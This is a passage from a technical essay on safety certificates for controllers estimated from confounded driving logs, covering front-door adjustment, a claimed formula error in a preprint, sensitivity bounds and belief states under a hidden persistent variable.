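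The comparison also can't isolate the effect of confounding, because the two controllers use different kinds of test as well as different data. The barrier test's settings provide no guarantee and are very permissive. Here h is a smoothed speed limit minus the speed, compressed to lie between −1 and 1, and the test requires only that its expected next value be at least about −0.5. For example, a car at position 7 with speed 4 is within the limit of 5, but its next position is 11, where the limit is 3. If it accelerates, it will be speeding there with probability 0.62, but the test allows this because the expected next value of h is about −0.23. In this state the recorded drivers accelerate equally rarely at every level of slipperiness that can occur, so the recorded and true figures for acceleration are identical and better data would not change the test's result.

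By that point, even the hardest braking leaves a 38% chance of speeding at the next step. The controller should have slowed down earlier, and the certificate can account for this because its Q-values cover the rest of the trip. This may explain much of the difference between the two controllers.

In some states the biased log even makes the barrier test safer. A car at position 9 with speed 4 will be at position 13 after one step, again with a limit of 3. The appendix's distributions give these chances of obeying that limit:

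| Command | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the log | 0.838 | 0.667 | 0.573 | 0.400 | 0.206 |
| True | 0.867 | 0.700 | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.267 |

The order of the commands is the same in both rows. With the true statistics, the expected value of h after accelerating is −0.42, above the required −0.49, so the barrier test would allow +1. With the recorded statistics, the expected value is −0.53, which fails the test, so the controller must use 0, the safer command.

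In every state of the simulation, the log either overstates the risk of accelerating at the next step or matches the true risk. This is because drivers accelerate more readily when the grip is good, which is also when a command to accelerate adds the most speed. So wherever the barrier test allowed acceleration on the log's figures, it would also have allowed it on the true ones. But light braking can look safer than it is, as the −1 column shows, so the log's figures may still have led the controller to a wrong choice in other states.

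Two more runs would distinguish between the explanations. The first would use the true deployment statistics in the barrier test. If the test still failed, the problem would be in the test or its settings. The second would use a Q-function calculated from the recorded statistics in the certificate. If that version failed where the original succeeded, confounding would be the cause, because nothing else would have changed.

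Jing and Nakahira also gave the certificate an unbiased Q-function instead of estimating one from the drivers' log, an advantage that a real designer wouldn't have. They note that existing methods could supply such an estimate. The simulation therefore tests how the certificate performs once the confounding has been removed.

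## Estimating the safety Q-function despite the hidden cause

A log that omits the ice can still be used to estimate how safe each action is if it also records a mediator, a quantity through which the action's whole effect passes. The calculation that uses the mediator is called front-door adjustment. Jing and Nakahira describe it as one way to obtain the unbiased Q-function that they assumed in their simulation. Their certificate also works with a Q-function obtained by other methods, as long as the hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step.

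Suppose the car in the bend also records its brake torque, the turning force that the brakes apply to the wheels, as either hard or light. On both dry road and ice, the torque matches the driver's command 95% of the time, and a fault produces the opposite torque in the other 5%. The outcome depends only on the torque and the grip, so the earlier probabilities for braking hard now apply to hard torque, and those for easing off apply to light torque. A controller that commands hard braking without seeing the ice then leaves the road with probability 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.096. If it commands easing off, the probability is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.024. A designer who has only the log must estimate the 0.10 and the 0.02 from it.

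### Front-door adjustment

The recorded drivers can see the ice and brake hard mostly on dry roads, as before. In 10,000 bends, their log contains on average:

| Command | Torque | Cases | Left the road | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | Hard | 7,030 | 95 | 0.0135 |
| Brake hard | Light | 370 | 1 | 0.0027 |
| Ease off | Hard | 130 | 45 | 0.346 |
| Ease off | Light | 2,470 | 171 | 0.069 |

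Counting accidents by command gives a rate of 0.013 for braking hard and 0.083 for easing off, which is the wrong order. Counting by torque also gives the wrong order, with 0.020 for hard torque and 0.061 for light torque, because hard torque usually follows a hard-braking command and therefore usually occurs on a dry road.

The faults make a fair comparison possible. Among drivers who gave the same command, the ice had no influence on which torque they got, so the difference between hard and light torque within that group is due to the torque alone. The two groups met very different amounts of ice, 69% for drivers who eased off and 3% for those who braked. Together they make up all the fast cars, of which 20% were on ice. Weighting each group by its size therefore restores the true mix:

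- Hard torque: 0.74 × 0.0135 + 0.26 × 0.346 = 0.10
- Light torque: 0.74 × 0.0027 + 0.26 × 0.069 = 0.02

Combining these with the 95% and 5% gives 0.096 and 0.024, the correct accident probabilities for the two commands, although nobody ever recorded the grip. In general,

$$P_{\text{dep}}(x' \mid x,u) = \sum_m P_{\text{rec}}(m \mid x,u) \sum_{u'} P_{\text{rec}}(u' \mid x)\,P_{\text{rec}}(x' \mid x,u',m),$$

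where m is the mediator. There are two actions in the formula. The action u is the one whose safety we want to know, and it matters only for the torque it produces. The action u′ runs over everything the recorded drivers did, and averaging over it removes the link between their choices and the ice.

The formula is correct under three conditions:

1. The action affects the next state only through the mediator.
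2. Once we know the observable state, nothing hidden influences both the action and the mediator.
3. Once we know the observable state and the action, nothing hidden influences both the mediator and the next state.

The first condition fails if, for example, drivers who brake hard also steer differently. Shi and colleagues note that one can then identify from the log only the part of the effect that passes through the mediator. They suggest that the conditions may hold in medicine, where a patient's attitude can affect both the choice of treatment and the recovery, while the dose depends on age, weight and clinical condition. But if doctors adjust the dose for something missing from the patient's file, the second and third conditions can also fail.

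The method also needs the mediator to differ from the action sometimes. In the table, almost all the information about hard braking on ice comes from the 130 drivers who eased off and got hard torque anyway. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the accident probability of 0.096 runs from about 0.076 to 0.116. More reliable brakes would make the log less informative for this method, because it would contain only two or three such cases if the brakes carried out 99.9% of commands, and none if they were perfect.

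### An anti-lock system that reacts to ice

Real brakes often respond to the road. An anti-lock system releases the brakes when the wheels start to skid. This makes the torque depend on the grip as well as the command, so the second and third conditions both fail.

Suppose the torque follows the command 95% of the time on dry road, as before. On ice, the system lets only half of the hard-braking commands produce hard torque, and it prevents hard torque altogether when the driver eases off. The car itself is now safer. Commanding hard braking leads to an accident with probability 0.06 and easing off with probability 0.02. Front-door adjustment applied to the new log gives very different answers:

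| Command | True accident probability | Counted by command | Front-door estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0.060 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Ease off | 0.020 | 0.069 | 0.034 |

The adjusted figure for braking is slightly worse than the raw one, and the order is still wrong. The drivers who eased off and got hard torque were all on dry road, so none of them had an accident, and the method therefore counts hard torque as harmless even in the conditions that make drivers ease off.

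No test on the commands, torques and outcomes can reveal this failure, because any pattern in them could have come from a system that meets all three conditions. Such a system can produce any pattern if its hidden variable determines both what the driver does and what would happen under each torque. A designer therefore has to know how the brakes work. Recording when the anti-lock system intervenes would help, because an intervention is a sign of ice.

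### From one step to a Q-function

A certificate also needs the safety of the later steps. Jing and Nakahira take an iterative method from Shi and colleagues and apply it to the frozen version of the log. The method estimates a mediator-level Q-function, which depends on the observable state x, the steps left k, the recorded action u and the mediator m:

$$Q_M(x,k,u,m) = \sum_{x'} P_{\text{rec}}(x' \mid x,u,m)\,V^{\pi}(x',k-1).$$

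The calculation starts with V(x, 0), which is 1 for safe states and 0 for others, and then repeats two operations:

1. For every recorded step, look up the current estimate of V at the next state. Fit a function of x, k, u and m that predicts this number with the smallest squared error. With few states and actions, the fit is just an average for each combination.
2. Update V by averaging the fitted function over the recorded actions u′, over the mediator given u, and over the actions u that the reference policy π would choose:

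$$V^{\pi}(x,k) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x,k) \sum_m P_{\text{rec}}(m \mid x,u) \sum_{u'} P_{\text{rec}}(u' \mid x)\,Q_M(x,k,u',m).$$

The first round gives the correct values for one remaining step, the second gives those for two, and so on. With H steps and an exact fit, H rounds are enough.

In the bend with the original brakes, the first round gives V(fast, 1) = 0.94. The second round averages the values of the states that the recorded cars reached next. For hard torque, the average is 0.986 after a braking command and 0.654 after easing off, which combine to 0.90. For light torque, the averages are 0.973 and 0.898, which combine to 0.9536. The combined values match the earlier sections' Q-values for two steps left, even though the log omits the ice. Allowing for the faults, commanding hard braking has a Q-value of 0.9027 and easing off 0.9509. The margins are −0.024 and +0.024, so the certificate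 correctly rejects hard braking.

### An error in the printed formula for Q

The last operation turns the mediator-level function into the Q-function that the certificate uses. Here the preprint of Jing and Nakahira contains an error. Its equation 54 is, in the notation above,

$$Q^{\pi}(x,k,u) = \sum_m P_{\text{rec}}(m \mid x,u)\,Q_M(x,k,u,m).$$

This averages over the mediator but keeps the recorded action fixed at u. If we insert the definition of Q_M, the mediator drops out:

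$$\sum_m P_{\text{rec}}(m \mid x,u) \sum_{x'} P_{\text{rec}}(x' \mid x,u,m)\,V^{\pi}(x',k-1) = \sum_{x'} P_{\text{rec}}(x' \mid x,u)\,V^{\pi}(x',k-1).$$

The right-hand side uses the recorded statistics for the first step, the biased figures that front-door adjustment was meant to replace. In the bend with one step left, equation 54 gives an accident probability of 0.95 × 0.0135 + 0.05 × 0.0027 = 0.013 for commanding hard braking, but the true probability is 0.096.

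The correct formula also averages over the recorded actions:

$$Q^{\pi}(x,k,u) = \sum_m P_{\text{rec}}(m \mid x,u) \sum_{u'} P_{\text{rec}}(u' \mid x)\,Q_M(x,k,u',m).$$

Equation 52, the paper's formula for V, includes this average and is correct, as is the corresponding formula in Shi and colleagues. So equations 52 and 54 contradict each other. V should be the average of Q over the reference policy's actions, but with one step left, equation 52 gives V = 0.94, while averaging the Q-values from equation 54 gives 0.952.

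The mistake begins at equation 43, which assumes that the next state, given the action and the mediator, has the same probability distribution in the log as in deployment. This is false in the bend example. A controller that can't see the ice leaves the road after hard torque with probability 0.10, whatever it commanded. In the log, the driver's command is evidence about the ice, so the probability after hard torque is 0.0135 if the driver had commanded hard torque and 0.346 if the driver had eased off.

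The error matters because the paper's control algorithm uses equation 54 at every step to decide which actions to allow. With one step left:

| Command | Margin from equation 54 | Correct margin |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | +0.035 | −0.036 |
| Ease off | −0.035 | +0.036 |

Implementing the algorithm as printed would produce a filter that forbids easing off. Adding one sum over quantities the algorithm already uses for V fixes this. The error doesn't affect the theorems about the certificate, which concern the true Q-function, or the simulation, which didn't use this estimate.

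### An estimate with a confidence interval

A regression can go wrong if the fitted function has the wrong shape. Shi and colleagues therefore combine it with a second method, importance sampling, which skips the Q-function and reweights the recorded outcomes. One factor in each weight corrects for how often the new policy would visit the state. The other is

$$\rho(m,u,x) = \frac{\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x)\,P_{\text{rec}}(m \mid x,a)}{P_{\text{rec}}(m \mid x,u)},$$

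which compares how likely the recorded mediator is under the new policy with how likely it was after the recorded action u.

The policy that commands each action half the time makes hard and light torque equally likely. A case in which the torque matched the command gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and a case with a fault gets 0.5/0.05 = 10. Multiplying the accidents in the table of 10,000 bends by these weights gives 50 + 10 + 450 + 90 = 600, for the correct accident rate of 0.06. But 450 of the 600 come from 45 accidents, and importance sampling can have a large variance when a few cases count for so much. Regression can instead have a large bias if its model is wrong.

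The combined estimator adds three correction terms to the regression estimate, which average to zero when the fitted models are right. It requires a correct model of how the mediator depends on the action. With that model, it converges to the true value if either the state-visit weights are right or the Q-function and the frequencies of the recorded actions are both right, a property called double robustness.

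Each recorded trajectory contributes one number to the estimate, and the trajectories are independent, so the usual interval applies, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Shi and colleagues prove that its coverage approaches 95% as the number of trajectories grows. The interval accounts only for sampling error. For the car with the anti-lock system, it would have been just as narrow but centered on a wrong value. It also describes the average value of a whole policy, whereas a certificate compares actions in each state.

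Shi and colleagues' toy experiment had two states, three actions and a hidden variable that was +1 or −1 with equal probability. The recorded operator chose a non-zero action about 71% of the time when the hidden variable was +1 and 29% when it was −1. A standard estimator stayed biased however many trajectories they added. They then deliberately added errors to the components of their own estimator. In one version they added noise to the Q-function and shrank the action frequencies by up to a quarter, and in another they shifted the state-visit weights by 0.5. The estimator still converged in both cases.

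In a second simulation, three standard methods received the mediator as an extra state variable. They remained badly biased, while the new estimator had the smallest error and its intervals covered the truth about as often as they should. So measuring the mediator isn't enough if the analysis treats it as just another state variable.

Shi and colleagues applied their method to real data from a week of ride requests in one city. The action was whether to offer a customer a 20% coupon, and the mediator was the discount finally applied to the ride, which also depended on other promotions. They compared a policy that offers coupons at random to half of all customers with one that offers them to 70% of customers in areas with many idle drivers and to 30% elsewhere. Their method favoured the targeted policy, with an estimated difference (targeted minus random) of 0.63 and a 95% interval from 0.03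 to 1.23. The standard method favoured the random policy, with an estimated difference of −0.96 and an interval from −2.07 to 0.14.

They expected the targeted policy to do better and take the result as support for their method. The support is fairly weak, because nobody knows the true difference, the first interval only just excludes zero, the second includes it, and the two overlap slightly. The mediator conditions are plausible, because customers see the final discount without knowing which promotion produced it. But if staff also changed the other promotions during a thunderstorm, the discount would depend on the hidden cause, as the torque does in a car with anti-lock brakes.

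### Proxies and instruments

If there is no suitable mediator, imperfect measurements of the hidden variable may work instead. Suppose the log contains two rough indicators of ice, a tyre-noise reading and the air temperature. Their errors are unrelated, neither affects the car's path, and the designer doesn't know how accurate either is. A method called proximal learning finds a score for each of the two possible noise readings so that, among hard-braking cars, the average score matches the accident rate both on cold days and on mild ones. That gives two equations for the two scores. Averaging the scores over all cars, not only those that braked hard, then gives the accident rate for deployment.

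For example, suppose the noise sensor is right 80% of the time on either surface, and 90% of icy bends and 30% of dry ones are cold. If the brakes always obey, the sensor reads "ice" for 24.6% of the cars that braked hard on cold days and 20.2% of those that did so on mild days, and their accident rates are 0.0385 and 0.0020. The scores that fit these rates are 0.667 for "ice" and −0.167 for "dry". Over all fast cars, 32% of readings are "ice", so the average score is 0.32 × 0.667 − 0.68 × 0.167 = 0.10, the true accident rate. The calculation divides by the difference between 24.6% and 20.2%, so with poor indicators or little data, a small sampling error can greatly change the answer. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proximal learning in a sequential problem to correct the reward term of the Bellman equation when the recorded actions depended on a hidden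 context.

An instrument is a measured variable that changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden variable and has no other effect on the outcome. A dashboard alert that tells drivers to brake, switched on by a coin toss, would qualify. Suppose the alert raises the share of drivers who brake hard from 90% to 100% on dry road and from 10% to 30% on ice. Overall, hard braking rises from 74% to 86% and accidents rise from 2.8% to 4.4%. Dividing the rise in accidents by the rise in hard braking gives 0.016/0.12 = 0.133 as the extra risk of braking hard. The true average over all bends is 0.08. The estimate is too high because it describes only the drivers whom the alert persuaded, a third of whom were on ice, compared with a fifth of all drivers. To estimate the average for all bends, a designer needs a further assumption, such as that the persuaded drivers met typical conditions. Jing and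 Nakahira list several methods that extend instruments to sequences of decisions.

### Bounds when nothing identifies Q

Many logs contain no mediator, proxy or instrument, but they still put bounds on the probability that an action is safe. In the original log of the bend, the bounds for hard braking are 0.73 and 0.99. The bounds for easing off are wider, 0.24 and 0.98, because 74% of drivers didn't try it.

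These ranges are too wide to rank the two actions. Assumption-free bounds like these can't rank any pair of actions. The first action might have failed whenever drivers didn't take it, and the second might have succeeded whenever drivers didn't take the second, or the reverse.

Even wide bounds can show that a model is wrong. Taufiq (2025) derives bounds for sequences of decisions that hold under any unmeasured confounding, and uses them to test digital twins, simulation models of a particular real system. In the bend example, a simulator that gave hard braking a safety probability of 0.60 would contradict the log, but one that gave the biased figure of 0.986 would pass the test.

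Sensitivity models narrow the bounds by limiting how strongly the hidden variable influenced the recorded choices. One common version compares the odds of an action when the hidden variable is known with the odds when it isn't:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^b(u \mid x,w)\,/\,\big(1-\pi^b(u \mid x,w)\big)}{P_{\text{rec}}(u \mid x)\,/\,\big(1-P_{\text{rec}}(u \mid x)\big)} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

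With Γ = 1 there is no confounding. With Γ = 2, ice can be at most twice as common among drivers who eased off as among those who braked hard. The unseen accident rate for braking is then at most twice the recorded one. In the bend, the one-step safety probabilities become:

| Γ | Brake hard | Ease off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.931 |
| 2 | 0.983 to 0.988 | 0.880 to 0.956 |
| 10 | 0.955 to 0.990 | 0.470 to 0.977 |
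| 25.6 | 0.900 to 0.990 | 0.269 to 0.980 |
| No limit | 0.730 to 0.990 | 0.242 to 0.982 |
| **True value** | **0.90** | **0.98** |

Ice was 25.6 times as common among drivers who eased off, so only the last two ranges contain the true values. For any Γ below about 5.1, the ranges for hard braking and easing off don't overlap, and hard braking appears safer. A designer who considered a fivefold imbalance generous would therefore confidently conclude, wrongly, that hard braking is safer. At higher values of Γ, the ranges overlap and don't show which action is safer.

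Γ can't be determined from the log. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) points out that choosing it takes domain expertise. The paper instead fits a collection of models, each with its own hidden variable and all compatible with the recorded data, and measures uncertainty by how much their Q-functions differ. The result depends on which models the designer includes. If none of them has drivers who react strongly to ice, the models may give similar Q-functions that are all wrong.

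Over several steps, the possible errors multiply. If a hidden cause can distort the weight of each decision by a factor of 2, it can distort the weight of a ten-step trip by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Researchers have limited this growth by restricting when confounding can occur. According to Shi and colleagues, Namkoong and colleagues (2020) bound a policy's value when a hidden cause affected only a single decision, and Kallus and Zhou (2020) do so when the hidden variable has no memory. The second restriction resembles Jing and Nakahira's assumption of fresh values. It lets a designer bound the transition probabilities separately at each step and carry the worst case backwards:

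$$\underline{V}(x,k) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x,k)\,\min_{P}\,\sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u)\,\underline{V}(x',k-1),$$

where the minimum runs over all transition probabilities that the log and the chosen Γ allow, and x is a safe state. Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, develop methods that need no model of the transitions. They extend temporal-difference learning, which updates a value estimate after each recorded step, to confounded logs in which some actions may never occur in some states.

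*Off-policy Predictive Control with Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Marmarelis, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model in a controller that plans ahead. The model limits the hidden confounding between whole sequences of future actions and states, and yields sharp bounds, the narrowest that this assumption permits. Unlike earlier sensitivity models, it allows confounding with memory, as when an icy stretch lasts for several seconds. They tested it on a wide range of simulated systems with random disturbances, and report that a calibrated sensitivity model helped controllers earn higher rewards. However, a higher average reward does not guarantee a safety probability, and calibrating the model raises the same difficulty as choosing Γ.

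### A certificate built on bounds

A cautious certificate would allow an action only if its margin is non-negative under every set of transition probabilities consistent with the log. With one step left in the bend and a reference policy that chooses each action half the time, the margin of hard braking is half the difference between the two actions' safety probabilities. Without further assumptions, this margin lies between −0.126 and +0.374, and the margin of easing off lies between −0.374 and +0.126. Both ranges include negative values, so the cautious certificate rejects both actions.

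This doesn't contradict Jing and Nakahira's theorem that an allowed action always exists. For each possible set of transition probabilities, at least one of the two actions has a non-negative margin. But which action that is depends on the probabilities, and the controller has to choose without knowing which set is the true one.

If no single action passes, the controller can sample one from the reference policy. This doesn't lower the expected safety value, because margins average to zero under the reference policy whatever the true probabilities are. If the reference policy is deterministic, its own action always passes.

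The uncertainty then affects the start of the trip, where the reference policy must already meet the tolerance. For the half-and-half policy, the one-step safety probability is truly 0.94, but the log is only enough to guarantee 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.242 = 0.486, which is too low for any reasonable tolerance.

Knowledge of the physics can help more than a limit on Γ. Suppose the designer is sure that over one step, easing off is at least as safe as braking hard on any surface. The drivers who braked hard and stayed on the road, 73% of the total, would then have been at least as safe on average if they had eased off. Adding the 24.2% who eased off and stayed on the road gives a safety probability of at least 0.972 for easing off. The upper bound remains 0.982, and the true value is 0.98. The assumption also limits the safety probability of hard braking to at most 0.972, so easing off is at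 least as safe overall. But the assumption is false over two steps, because on a dry road hard braking is certain to leave the car slow and safe, while easing off may leave it fast and at risk at the next step.

A designer can also collect new data by running the reference policy on test cars. The policy's choices don't depend on the ice, so the ice doesn't confound the data, and if the policy tries every action, the designer can estimate a Q-value for each. Measuring a one-step safety probability of 0.94 to within 0.01 would take about 2,200 test bends, and the car would leave the road on about 130 of them.

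## When the hidden variable persists

Jing and Nakahira's certificate requires the hidden variable to take a fresh value at each step. Their motivating example, an icy road, fits this requirement poorly because a road that is icy now is usually still icy a second later.

How poorly the assumption that the hidden variable is independent from one step to the next fits depends partly on the length of a step. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 20 metres in one second and may have left a small patch of ice behind. If the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, the car moves only one metre between decisions, so it meets the same patch many times in a row. Even where the patches are small, a freezing night makes ice more likely at every step. Gusts of wind fit the assumption better.

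Jing and Nakahira's simulation draws a new slipperiness value at every step from a distribution that depends only on the car's position. It therefore meets the assumption by design and doesn't test what happens when slipperiness persists.

### Ice that lasts

Suppose the grip in the bend stays the same for the whole trip, icy with probability 0.2 and dry otherwise. A car that eases off twice is certain to stay on the road if it is dry and has a 0.84 probability of staying on if it is icy. The average is 0.968, compared with 0.9712 if the grip is redrawn at each step. If the car keeps easing off until it is slow or off the road, the average is 0.95 with constant grip and 0.964 with redrawn grip.

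The difference comes from what the car's speed reveals. After one easing-off, a car is still fast with probability 0.60 on ice and 0.40 on a dry road. Among the cars that are still fast, the share on ice is therefore

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.60}{0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.40} = 0.27.$$

Each further step at high speed raises the share again:

| Times the car has eased off and stayed fast | Probability of ice | Risk of easing off now | Risk of braking hard now |
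|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.036 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 0.229 |

In all four rows the car is in the observable state "fast", but the same action carries a different risk in each. The observable state no longer has the Markov property, and V and Q, as functions of that state alone, no longer give the right probabilities.

Lasting ice can give a higher safety probability than fresh values. If a car faced the risk of easing off at each of ten steps whatever its speed, the safety probability would be 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, with fresh values. With lasting ice it would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.87, because the accidents would be concentrated in the icy trips. In the bend, lasting ice lowers the safety probability, because cars on ice take longer to slow down and so are exposed to the risk for longer.

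The errors in this example are small, but they can change a decision. For the reference policy that chooses each action half the time, the true safety probability with two steps left is 0.922, while the memoryless calculation gives 0.9268. With a tolerance of 0.075, a designer using the memoryless value would wrongly conclude that the starting condition holds.

The filter can also allow the wrong action. Suppose the bend also has a gravel run-off lane that stops the car safely with probability 0.97 on either surface, and the reference policy always takes it. A car has eased off twice but is still fast, with one step left. The memoryless certificate gives easing off a margin of 0.98 − 0.97 = +0.01, so the filter allows it. The correct safety probability of easing off at this point is 0.964, so the margin is −0.006 and the filter should reject it.

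### The belief as part of the state

The standard remedy is to add the controller's belief about the hidden variable to the state. Let b(w) be the probability that the belief gives to the hidden value w. If the hidden variable is fixed, and the system moves from x to x′ under action u, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(w) = \frac{b(w)\,P(x' \mid x,u,w)}{\sum_{v} b(v)\,P(x' \mid x,u,v)}.$$

The 0.27 above comes from applying this formula once. If the hidden variable can change between steps, a second calculation then adjusts the probability for that possible change. For example, if the grip keeps its value with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes a fresh one, the 0.273 becomes 0.9 × 0.273 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.265.

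The controller's action appears in the formula only through its effect on x′, which is correct as long as the controller can't observe the ice.

The safety functions now take the belief as an extra argument:

$$Q^{\pi}(x,b,k,u) = \sum_{x'} \Big[\sum_w b(w)\,\tilde P(x' \mid x,u,w)\Big]\,V^{\pi}(x',b',k-1),$$

$$V^{\pi}(x,b,k) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x,b,k)\,Q^{\pi}(x,b,k,u).$$

The certificate is again Q minus V. Jing and Nakahira don't give this version, but their argument carries over if the belief is exact. The pair (x, b) has the Markov property because the probabilities for x′ depend only on x, b and u, and the controller can compute b′ from these and x′. Every step of the proof then applies to the pair, and at least one action still always passes. The starting condition becomes V(x₀, b₀, H) > 1 − ε, where b₀ is the belief before the trip.

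A function of beliefs is usually hard to compute, because a belief can take any of infinitely many values. But if the reference policy ignores the belief, the problem is much easier. The safety probability is then a plain average,

$$V^{\pi}(x,b,k) = \sum_w b(w)\,V^{\pi}_w(x,k),$$

where V_w is the safety value when the hidden variable starts at w, and the same holds for Q. A designer who distinguishes ten levels of grip needs ten tables, and the controller averages them as it drives.

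In the bend with two steps left, the half-and-half policy is safe with probability 1 on a dry road and 0.61 on ice, which averages to 0.922. Easing off first gives 1 and 0.72, which averages to 0.944, a margin of +0.022. If the car is still fast, the belief that the road is icy rises to 0.27, and the margin of easing off at the last step is +0.0545, compared with +0.04 in the memoryless certificate. Adding the margins as before gives 0.922 + 0.022 + 0.44 × 0.0545 = 0.968, which matches the safety probability calculated directly for a car that eases off twice.

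This probability is still an average over the two surfaces, and on an icy trip the belief may not rise fast enough to warn the controller.

### What an exact belief requires

Updating a belief about the hidden variable requires a prior, which is the belief before the first observation, and a model of what each action does under each hidden value. A designer needs neither when the hidden variable is redrawn at each step, because averages over it are enough.

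When the ice lasts, the one-step averages do not determine the probability of staying on the road. On a second road, only 10% of trips are icy, but the ice is worse. Braking hard on it always puts the car off the road, while easing off keeps the car fast with probability 0.8 and puts it off the road with probability 0.2. The dry rows are as before. Both roads then have the same one-step averages, which are 0.90 and 0.10 for braking hard, and 0.54, 0.44 and 0.02 for easing off. Yet a car that keeps easing off stays on the first road with probability 0.95 and on the second with probability 0.90.

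Methods that remove confounding from a driver's log therefore don't supply everything needed to form a belief about the grip. Front-door adjustment recovers the 0.10 and the 0.02 but doesn't split them into a dry part and an icy part, and a log that doesn't record grip doesn't contain the share of icy trips either. Whole trips by test cars provide some of this information, since at the second step of the two-step example, 1.2% of cars leave the first road and 1.6% leave the second. Distinguishing those two rates would take several thousand test bends. For tyre grip, a physical model of the car may be a better source.

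*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models needed to compute a belief are often unavailable, and that planning with beliefs is slow even when the models exist. Its controller replaces the belief with a short window of recent observations and actions. From this window, a learned predictor estimates the chance of a violation in the near future for each possible action. The controller discards actions whose predicted risk is above a limit. If every action is above the limit, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

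In tests on simulated patients with diabetes, whose meals and insulin absorption are hidden from the controller, the method kept adults' blood sugar in the target range 82% of the time, the best result among the methods compared. The computation took 144 seconds, compared with 1,351 for a belief-based planner. However, the method estimates only near-term risk and has no counterpart to the bound of 1 − ε on a whole trip.

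Liu and colleagues train their predictor on the controller's own trials. If they trained it instead on the histories of drivers who could see the ice, it would learn that recent hard braking is a sign of a dry road. In deployment, the controller's own hard braking would then wrongly lower the predictor's estimate of the risk.

### A fixed unknown parameter

Enwerem and colleagues assume that the hidden parameter never changes, which is the extreme case of persistence. In their simulated task, described earlier, a robot arm pushes a box into a slot, and the hidden parameter is the slot's geometry. The belief is a set of 16 weighted guesses, called particles. Each time the camera detects the markers on the shelf, the controller multiplies each particle's weight by how well that particle fits the camera reading. It redraws the particles when a few hold most of the weight.

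The controller then generates 64 candidate command sequences, each covering the next 0.6 seconds, and simulates every sequence with every particle. It scores each sequence by its expected cost, its cost in the worst cases, and a penalty if the tail-risk measure of the safety violation is above zero. The controller succeeded in 55% of trials at its least cautious setting and 82% at its most cautious, compared with 50% for a baseline that planned with only the average of the belief.

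Chance could easily produce the difference between nine successes in 11 trials and six. The baseline's 50% can't come from 11 trials, so it must have had a different number of trials. The baseline also lacked both tail-risk terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using the whole belief.

Enwerem and colleagues state that the tail-risk constraint's safety guarantee doesn't apply to the controller they ran, because it works with a finite sample and penalises violations of the constraint instead of ruling them out. This limitation is serious because the sample has only 16 particles. The most cautious setting is based on the worst 5% of outcomes, which here means a single particle, and the chance that none of 16 random draws comes from the true worst 5% is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Each decision also took about 1.2 seconds to compute and covered 0.05 seconds of motion.

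### Actions that reveal the hidden variable

When the hidden variable persists, learning about it can make later actions safer. Learning doesn't help in this way if the variable is redrawn at every step, because whatever the controller learns is out of date by the next step.

At the bend with the run-off lane and many steps left, easing off all the way is safe with probability 0.95, and taking the lane is the best choice, at 0.97. Suppose the driver can also tap the brakes first. The tap leaves the speed unchanged and shows whether the road is icy, but on an icy road it sends 1% of cars off the road. The driver can then ease off if the road is dry, where easing off is certain to be safe, and take the lane if it is icy. The safety probability becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.992. Despite its own small risk, the tap reduces the probability of failure by almost three-quarters, from 0.03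 to 0.008.

Whether the certificate allows the tap depends on the reference policy. If that policy always takes the lane, the tap has a Q-value of 0.968 against a V of 0.97, so its margin is negative and the filter rejects it. If the reference policy takes the lane unless the road is known to be dry, in which case it eases off, V is still 0.97 but the tap has a Q-value of 0.992 and passes easily. When the reference policy ignores the belief, gaining information does not raise an action's Q-value, because the assumed later actions never use that information. The shortcut of averaging one table per hidden value has this limitation.

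Enwerem and colleagues' planner has a similar limitation. It simulates each sequence of commands without accounting for what the camera will show along the way, so it never chooses a movement to get a better view of the slot.

Vahs and colleagues give information gathering a controller of its own. Their robots know the map but not their own position, and they have to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. A first controller steers towards the goal as if the robot were at the average of its particles. A second, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts the command so that the uncertainty about the position is expected to shrink. A safety filter then corrects the result. In two of the simulated tasks, they ran each combination 100 times and counted a run as a success if the robot reached the goal and never entered the forbidden region:

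| Controllers in use | Robot on a line | Robot near an antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Goal seeking only | 51% | 33% |
| With the safety filter | 51% | 5% |
| With information gathering | 3% | 40% |
| With both | 99% | 95% |

On the line, the robot's position sensor is most accurate at the edge of the forbidden region. Without the filter, the information-gathering controller drove the robot into that region in 97% of runs. Near the antenna, the filter alone kept the robot safe in 98% of runs, but the robot's position was too uncertain for it to pass, so it hardly ever reached the goal. A filter that accounts for uncertainty can therefore keep a robot safe but stop it from reaching its goal if nothing reduces the uncertainty.

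Vahs and colleagues also tested the design on a floating platform that imitates a spacecraft robot whose cameras have failed and that finds its position by bumping into walls. In one experiment, the platform bumped into a wall to better estimate its vertical position, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again before it reached the repair station.

### Conformal prediction

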